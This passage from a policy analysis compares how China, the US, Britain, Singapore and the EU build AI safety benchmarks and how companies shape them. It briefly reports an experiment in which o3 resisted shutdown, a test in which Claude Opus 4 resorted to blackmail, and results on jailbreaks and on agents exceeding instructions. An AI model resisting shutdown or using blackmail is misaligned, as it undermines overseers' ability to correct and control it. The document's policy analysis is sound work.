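The most obvious benefit for a developer is access to the market. Ding cites the consultancy Trivium, which counted 3,739 generative AI tools in China's algorithm registry. A company that helps draft a standard used in filing and registration learns early what officials will ask for. It can also point out requirements that would be impossible to meet, which helps officials too.

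A certificate also attracts companies. If CAICT certifies only products that do well and leaves names out when it reports bad results, the public will see only good results for named products, however many products fail. This policy wouldn't require any change to the test, and it would give companies a strong reason to enrol, because those that failed would lose little more than the time spent on testing. Oostrom found a similar imbalance between good and bad results in published drug trials.

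Security companies can also sell the products that the tests make necessary. In December 2024, Qihoo 360 founded its own alliance for the safety of large models, separate from CAICT's. Executives from Tencent Cloud, Lenovo, MiniMax and Baidu's cloud business attended the launch. According to 人民网's *360牵头成立大模型安全联盟*, Qihoo also introduced a platform there for testing the safety of AI systems and a filter for their output. Four months later, the authorities issued a standard, which Qihoo had helped write, requiring such testing and filtering.

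Strict rules would expand Qihoo's market, so its interest may be the opposite of a developer's. It is not known whether Qihoo argued for stricter rules. But at the launch its founder, Zhou Hongyi, warned that uncontrolled safety problems could lead regulators to impose more restrictions, and he hoped the alliance would persuade the public to tolerate small mistakes by AI models.

A company can benefit from testing its competitors, too. Ant Group, CAICT's partner in the test of DeepSeek R1, is affiliated with Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with DeepSeek's, so a bad result for R1 could have helped Qwen. But DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone could repeat the test if Ant and CAICT published the prompts.

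Companies can also gain good publicity by advising the institute. CAICT's 2026 report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and China Mobile, among others, for their support, and holds up the safety work of all three as an example. But it also praises the safety work of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which it doesn't thank, so the praise may reflect which companies have published their methods.

Commercial and official motives are harder to separate in state-owned companies. China Mobile, which is state-owned, helped draft the standard and sells AI services that have to meet it. A simple tally of the 41 drafters counts it as a company, which probably overstates how much the private sector's views shaped the text.

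### How far the tests cover frontier risks

None of the 31 risks in the national standard is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes human control. A request for help with a weapon could fall under terrorism or under "other content prohibited by laws", but a developer could write test questions under both headings without including such a request. The standard tests a chatbot's answers rather than its capabilities, so a model with dangerous knowledge would pass if it refused to share it.

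CAICT's researchers know about these dangers. Their 2026 report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials, and a safety test in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. But the report's examples of evaluations of dangerous capability thresholds are all foreign: METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started. The same passage gives the alliance's benchmark as the example of a content safety test.

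The voluntary commitments cover more than the tests do. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed by January 2026. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done to keep them. That month, CAICT and several partners launched a broader framework that added preventing frontier risks, and CAICT said it would promote the framework through disclosure and verification tests. It's unclear whether any of those tests has covered a dangerous capability.

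Zhang Linghan, a law professor and a named drafter of the national standard, has discussed in an interview how China regulates frontier models. According to ChinAI's summary, the rules don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This would explain why a compliance benchmark concentrates on content, since that is what the rules require companies to control.

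Testing outside the state institutes comes somewhat closer to frontier risks. In Dongbi's test of scientific misuse, 55.1% of models' answers were both fairly reliable and highly open to misuse, so a more accurate model could also be more dangerous. But the questions cover science and technology in general, and Dongbi had a commercial interest in the method, which checked answers against the company's own database of scientific papers.

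When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, it reported that the model beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find and confirm software vulnerabilities, but scored below it on ExploitBench, which measures offensive skill. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Zhipu also delayed releasing the model's weights by up to two weeks to make it harder to use for attacks, and that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as the reason for a delay. The published results warn of the model's risks but also advertise it, because a company can present a high CyberGym score as proof of a good product. They cover only hacking, so they don't fill the gap in frontier testing that SemiAnalysis found.

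Chinese institutions are giving the subject more attention. The city of Beijing opened a testing centre for data and AI security in March 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). In July, five days after the invitation to build the ministry's benchmark, a national network of AI safety organisations met privately in Shanghai to discuss how to evaluate frontier AI and set standards for it. Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) names several of the hosts. Because the meeting was private, companies and officials may be further along in planning tests of frontier AI than their published benchmarks suggest.

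## Government benchmarks in the United States, Britain, Singapore and the European Union, compared with China's

Governments outside China also need companies to help with safety tests, because companies employ many of the people who know how to write them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes four ways to divide the work:

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
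|---|---|---|
| A state institute alone | Independence, secure handling of information, classified data | Expensive, and does little to build up outside testers |
| A state institute with hired experts | Specialised knowledge, easier oversight, classified data | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants | Groups can check one another's work and try unusual methods | Less quality control and public accountability |
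| An AI company | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

The grants in the third row may come from a state institute or an AI company. If a company pays, the benchmark is a commissioned one, and Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the testers may be less impartial.

To choose among the four candidates, officials first ask who can develop the test. This depends on expertise, money, security clearances and how much access to the model the test requires. They then ask which of the capable candidates would be quickest and which is independent enough, given how serious the risk is. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, officials should consider whether they could tell if its test didn't work.

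For example, a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to a state institute. To test whether a model helps novices use public information, they recommend grants to several third parties, and possibly a legal duty on companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access to the model. They also warn against overestimating how often testers need a security clearance.

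Some of the paper's fifteen authors worked for organisations that could gain from this advice, including Apollo Research and the British state institute. The scheme also assigns each test as a whole, but a government can choose the hazard and let a company write the questions.

### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration set up the American test centre, the AI Safety Institute, at NIST in 2023. In August 2024, the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government. His department complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. It said "Innovators will no longer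 be limited by these standards," according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably follows from President Trump's 29 September order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the government's existing definition of AI, according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

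CAISSI's mission is narrower than AI safety as a whole. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This largely leaves out discrimination, bad medical advice and emotional dependence on chatbots. SSTI's summary of the 2025 announcement opens with almost the same list of duties, so the latest change seems to be mostly in wording.

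Even the 2025 change may have affected the tests less than the rhetoric suggests. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, examining biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. The institute was therefore already concentrating on national security under its old name.

The centre now also has an openly commercial purpose. It is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. It evaluates both American and "adversary" systems. These duties give it a reason to choose tests on which foreign models do badly.

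CAISI's published reports name Chinese models. NIST announced an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 from Zhipu, also called Z.ai. The centre appears to have published few comparable reports on American models since 2024, when it released named results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This may be because anyone can download and test an open Chinese model, whereas the centre needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased American one, and the developer may ask for confidentiality.

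The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Chris Fall resigned three months after taking over in April 2026, and Arvind Raman became acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

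In November, two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes critics' fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. No example of an altered finding has become public. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it has to rely on others for much of its work.

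The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on model safety had stopped. On 16 October, however, the centre and two security agencies issued guidance on handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This guidance may help developers, but buyers can't use it to find out how a particular model behaves.

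Companies also take part through a NIST consortium, which started with about 200 partners in 2024 and grew to about 280. In 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and set up six task groups. One covers bias and the limitations of generative tools, so NIST still works on the subject. But the agency hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Outsiders therefore know even less about how its members influence tests than about AILuminate's working group.

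### Testing agreements and the framework of August 2026

On 5 May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-release testing and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reports that the centre had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It therefore had agreements with five leading developers, which were its research partners as well as the companies whose models it tested.

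Four weeks later, on 2 June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for testing advanced models before release. They met the August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Companies can decline the tests, which measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

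The US government has classified the benchmark it uses to decide whether a model's hacking skills meet its threshold. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a good reason: attackers could use a detailed benchmark to improve their own systems. It also notes that customers, researchers and smaller developers can't check whether the government applies its rules consistently.

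Officials could keep the benchmark's items secret but publish its design, as Truong and colleagues recommend, and say who decides whether a model passes. At present, if officials reviewed one company's model but not its rival's, outsiders couldn't tell whether the benchmark or favouritism explained the difference. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that much of the information needed for cyber tests isn't classified, so the government could fund outside groups to write additional public ones.

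The definition of a covered model is also vague. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd from a safety perspective, because users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it once people have copies. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that, for this reason, tests for misuse of open models need especially extensive access.

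The exclusion helps companies that release open models, such as Nvidia, but doesn't obviously help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose strongest models are closed. Those three companies' comments on the draft therefore probably don't explain the exclusion. The administration may have wanted to promote American open models.

The Next Web reports that the government gets 30 days to examine a covered model before release, and argues that this makes the voluntary review a gate in practice. The leading model changes every seven weeks on average, and 30 days is about three-fifths of that time. A company that agrees to the review could therefore lose much of its lead if a rival declines.

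### DualChem

In late October 2026, CAISSI and Scale AI released DualChem, their first joint benchmark, which tests how models answer chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, since the same process might make a useful or a harmful substance.

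The two partners had signed a research agreement in February 2025. According to Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, the idea for DualChem came out of the company's early contact with the AI Safety Institute. Scale asked which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. DualChem therefore fits the second approach in Thurnherr and colleagues' scheme, in which a state institute works with outside experts.

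Scale may not have been hired in the usual sense, though, because American law lets the government contribute staff, equipment and data to this kind of agreement but doesn't let it pay the partner. Scale therefore had to benefit in another way, for example by gaining a reputation that would help it win contracts. Fenkell said the company could build such tests "over and over again" in any domain the government cares about.

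DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis and information management. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models:

| What Scale measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical accuracy | About 50% |
| Accuracy of the best models | About 67% |
| Models' severity ratings compared with experts' | Significant variation |
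| Answers to questions a model considered dual-use | Models usually answered anyway |

The last result most surprised Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead. Her team had expected models to refuse more often when they identified high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but it found no such relationship. Apparently, the models could recognise a possible danger without this affecting whether they answered.

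This result is awkward for developers, and a list of explicit requests for poison would probably have missed it. WMDP, which Scale helped write, already had chemistry questions about background knowledge that don't openly ask for anything harmful, so Scale's claim that existing benchmarks concentrate on explicit requests isn't true of all of them. But WMDP treats a refusal as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, whereas DualChem compares a model's assessment of the risk with its decision to answer.

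A high accuracy score on DualChem is hard to interpret because the same knowledge that helps a chemistry student may also help a criminal. The score also doesn't measure uplift, the extra help a model gives beyond what a person could manage without it, although Sehwag said the team wanted to study this. A model with 50% accuracy would add little if novices with a search engine could answer 45% of the questions, but it could add a lot if they could answer only 10%. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare novices who use the model with novices who have only ordinary tools.

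The government's choice of chemistry also left most of the design open, including which questions to ask, how severe each one was and when a model should refuse. Sehwag worked on the benchmark alongside CAISSI, but it's unclear which partner made the final decisions on these points. If Scale did, a company decided what counted as dangerous within the hazard the government chose.

Scale has a complicated stake in the test results because of its ties to AI developers, which buy its training data. Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after Scale's agreement with the US government. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board.

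FedScoop describes Scale as a company that builds testing infrastructure and doesn't mention Meta's stake. Fenkell said the team had kept the data from models so that the scores could be trusted. That guards against ordinary training on the test, but not against someone at Scale sharing the questions with Meta. Nothing suggests that this happened. The government could still reduce the risk by holding the questions itself or requiring a barrier between Scale's testing staff and its owners and clients.

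Truong and colleagues worry that Scale's tests may resemble the training data it sells. If they do, a client's model might get a higher accuracy score. On a dual-use test, though, the client might not want a higher score. It would benefit more from knowing in advance how severe the experts rated each question, because it could train its model to refuse the right questions.

The launch coverage reports results only for the whole group of models, so readers can't use it to check whether Meta's models did unusually well. Publishing each model's score and refusal rate would allow that check without revealing any questions.

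### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and gave it enough money to hire researchers from leading AI companies. Of the governments compared here, Britain comes closest to having a state institute that develops its own tests, although the institute also works with companies and publishes many of its tools.

The best known of these tools is Inspect, free evaluation software that the institute released in May 2024. Thurnherr and colleagues cite it as an example of how governments can help outside testers. A university group can use it to run the same test on several companies' models without writing its own software to send prompts and collect grades. The institute also helps maintain a public collection of tests for Inspect, many of them written by outside contributors.

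Open software makes it easier to check how someone ran a test, but it doesn't help decide which hazards the test should cover. The institute keeps some of its questions private, especially those about weapons, so researchers may not be able to judge whether a British test's questions are the right ones.

In October 2024 the institute published the benchmark AgentHarm with Gray Swan, the security company that later worked with Nvidia. AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks in which a user asks an AI agent to do something harmful, such as order a forged passport. Its 11 categories include copyright, harassment, fraud and terrorism, and it reports results for named models. A state institute and a company with customers in the industry were evidently willing to include copyright, over which AI developers face lawsuits.

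Getting access to models before release was harder. Developers had promised to cooperate at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release. Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. British law doesn't require developers to give this access, so the British institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

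Britain's AI Safety Institute may sometimes have withheld names because its legal powers are weak. In May 2024, it published results for five models from major developers, identified only by colour. Readers learned that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but not which companies should fix the problem first. CAICT in China also leaves out most names, despite having much closer ties to regulators, so weak legal powers aren't the only reason for withholding them.

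In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Officials said it would concentrate on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is unusually direct evidence that a government can change what a state tester measures. Elected ministers made the decision, and it was public, so voters could at least object to it.

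It's harder to tell how much the tests changed. The institute's main published results had already covered chemistry, biology, cyberattacks, agents and safeguards, and it still studies some everyday harms, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The biggest loss may be tests it would have written under its original remit, which nobody can count.

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. It later signed similar agreements with other developers. These agreements made the government a possible customer of companies whose models its institute tests. As a customer, it has a reason to want accurate results, but it may not want to publish bad ones when it is also courting investment.

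### Singapore's foundation and joint tests

Singapore involves companies from the start. In 2023 its media and technology regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops open testing tools. The regulator and companies including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce became premier members, responsible for setting the foundation's direction. Dozens of other companies joined without that role.

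In Singapore, companies and a regulator have set priorities together, whereas in most of the other cases here a government consults companies about a test. Singapore's arrangement gives large foreign developers a chance to influence those priorities, but it is at least public. Singapore has no leading AI developer of OpenAI's size to protect, so its interest may be closer to a buyer's. Its companies and public services mostly need to know whether models that others built will work safely there.

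In 2024, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, which lets users run existing benchmarks and attacks on a language model. The next year, a pilot scheme paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing companies. The testers examined finished products, such as a hospital's tool for summarising records, instead of the underlying models. These tests can find harms that a general benchmark misses, because the testers know who will use the product and for what. But the organisation that owns the product also helps decide what to test.

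Singapore has also led tests with other countries' institutes. In a 2025 exercise, participants tested two open models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, nonviolent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. People also had to check the ratings from the model used to grade responses, because its accuracy varied with the language.

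Four of those five subjects are categories in AILuminate, whose makers had already worked with the AI Verify Foundation. The governments may have started from a list of hazards that an industry consortium drew up. This would have saved officials from ten language groups the time needed to negotiate their own definitions. But anything the consortium left out could also be missing from tests that look purely governmental.

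Choosing open models let institutes from countries without a major developer take part on equal terms, because they didn't need a company's permission. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led on cyberattacks, so each country could contribute where it had the most experience.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU has the strongest legal powers but has written few test questions of its own. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through simulated attacks, using state-of-the-art methods. Since the Act doesn't specify those methods, much depends on a code of practice published in July 2025.

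The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code. One of the vice-chairs, Anka Reuel, also co-wrote the paper by Thurnherr and colleagues and co-led the interviews with benchmark users. About 1,000 participants commented on drafts, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Developers had no vote on the text, but they attended separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained that the workshops gave developers privileged access.

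The published drafts provide a better record than exists for AILuminate or for the American framework. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to consider. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for possible consideration. The final code requires developers to examine four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
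- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Campaigners objected to the change, which suited developers that wanted fewer obligations. But the drafters also had to decide what counts as a systemic risk under the Act, and some experts thought discrimination was a problem with particular uses of AI, such as hiring, which other parts of the law cover. The drafts show when discrimination lost its place, but not whose argument persuaded the drafters.

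Loss of control and harmful manipulation are also on the final list. Neither is an easily tested problem that companies have already fixed, so the industry can't simply have dictated the list. Some companies also disliked the result. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Developers write or choose the tests. They must usually bring in independent outside evaluators too, with exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified one. Developers report the results to the AI Office, and much of what they submit stays confidential. The office can also test models itself and has sought contractors to develop evaluations, with a budget of about €9 million. If it relies on them, the EU will move closer to the American arrangement with Scale and will face the same question about contractors' other clients.

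A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. A bad test score doesn't automatically lead to either, since a developer can respond by adding safeguards.

### How the arrangements compare

| | Who picks the hazards | Who writes the items | Who sees the items | Do results name the model? | What follows from a bad result |
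|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, DualChem | The government | Scale AI with CAISSI | The partners | Not in the launch coverage | Nothing automatic; officials can use the result in policy |
| United States, August framework | The White House, after comments from developers | Undisclosed | People with clearance; otherwise unclear | No public results | Undisclosed; the review is voluntary |
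| Britain | The institute, within ministers' priorities | The institute, sometimes with companies | Staff and partners; some tests are public | Sometimes | The developer decides |
| Singapore | The regulator with companies and other governments | Existing benchmark makers, institutes and testers | Often everyone | Depends on the exercise | No automatic penalty |
| European Union | Independent experts, after consultation | Mostly developers and their evaluators | Developers, evaluators and partly the AI Office | Public reporting is limited | Possible fines or withdrawal if the developer breaks the law |
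| China, national standard | State bodies and companies on the drafting list | Developers, regulators or outside testers | Whoever holds the question bank | Not required | Possible trouble with filing or registration |
| China, CAICT | CAICT and its industry alliance | CAICT with partners | Unclear | Mostly not when results are bad | Probably no certificate |

Bad results can have legal consequences in the EU and China, yet developers there can write many of the test items. In Britain and the United States, state institutes have more control over the items but no general power to stop a release. Someone worried about conflicts of interest would give developers the least control where failing has legal consequences, because that is where they gain the most from an easy test.

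This pattern has a practical reason. A rule has to cover every company within its scope, and a small state institute couldn't write and run a suitable test for each of the thousands of AI tools in China's registry alone. It can examine a few leading models in depth if their developers cooperate. A regulator could combine the two approaches by letting developers run their own tests and then checking a random sample with questions the developers haven't seen. China's standard allows this by letting regulators use their own question banks, and the EU's AI Office can also run its own evaluations.

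Companies also have a say in the choice of hazards almost everywhere, but their role ranges from commenting on a draft to sitting on the body that sets priorities. DualChem is the clearest exception, if Fenkell's account is right. Even for DualChem, the government chose only a broad subject.

Security agencies and regulators seem to have pushed the Western tests towards a similar list of weapons and cyberattacks. The companies' own safety policies cover these risks too. This could mean that governments adopted the companies' priorities, that companies anticipated what governments would ask for, or that both consider these the worst risks. Comparing the final lists can't show which explanation is right.

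### Should each country build its own tests?

If foreign companies and governments choose which hazards to test for, the tests may miss a country's own problems. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (2026), Deshmukh, who works at an Indian think tank, calls for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that domestic institutions should be able to design, audit and validate tests that reflect local languages, laws, risks and priorities. She points to Indian studies of caste and religious stereotypes that Western fairness tests capture poorly.

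Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much foreign benchmarks distort decisions in India. But the case for local knowledge is strong for some hazards. An American test writer may not recognise a surname that reveals someone's caste, and even a good translation of the test won't add a question the writer didn't think to ask. CAISI's duty to promote American dominance of international standards also gives other countries a reason not to leave deciding what to test entirely to the US government.

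The argument is weaker for hazards that are the same everywhere. A nerve agent is as deadly in India as in the United States, and few countries have both the chemists and the classified information to write a good test for it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that countries pool research, and that institutes in countries with leading developers might run the most critical tests for others. India could then spend its money on tests that nobody else is likely to write.

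Pooling requires trust, however. If CAISI tests an American model and keeps the result secret, India can't tell whether the model passed. The American centre would have to share its findings, including bad ones about companies its government wants to promote. Joint tests partly solve this because each institute can check the others' methods, but so far they have mainly used open models. A small country can't easily insist on early access to a closed model, because the developer could delay releasing it there or not release it there at all.

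National benchmarks can also serve a government at its citizens' expense. A country that writes its own can test for caste discrimination, but it can also test for "harming the national image", as China's standard does. Deshmukh wants independent bodies to open up the process, which would help, but she doesn't explain who would appoint or fund them.

Many separate tests would be expensive too. If 20 countries each required 2,000 questions, a developer would have to handle up to 40,000 questions and 20 sets of grading rules. OpenAI or Google could afford this more easily than a new company, so a policy meant to reduce the power of large foreign developers might protect them from competition.

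Countries could avoid some of the cost by sharing a core test and adding local sections. MLCommons did something similar when it asked an Indian organisation to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex crimes for its existing categories. Indian experts controlled the wording but not the list of hazards, which matters more for a country that wants sovereignty over its tests.
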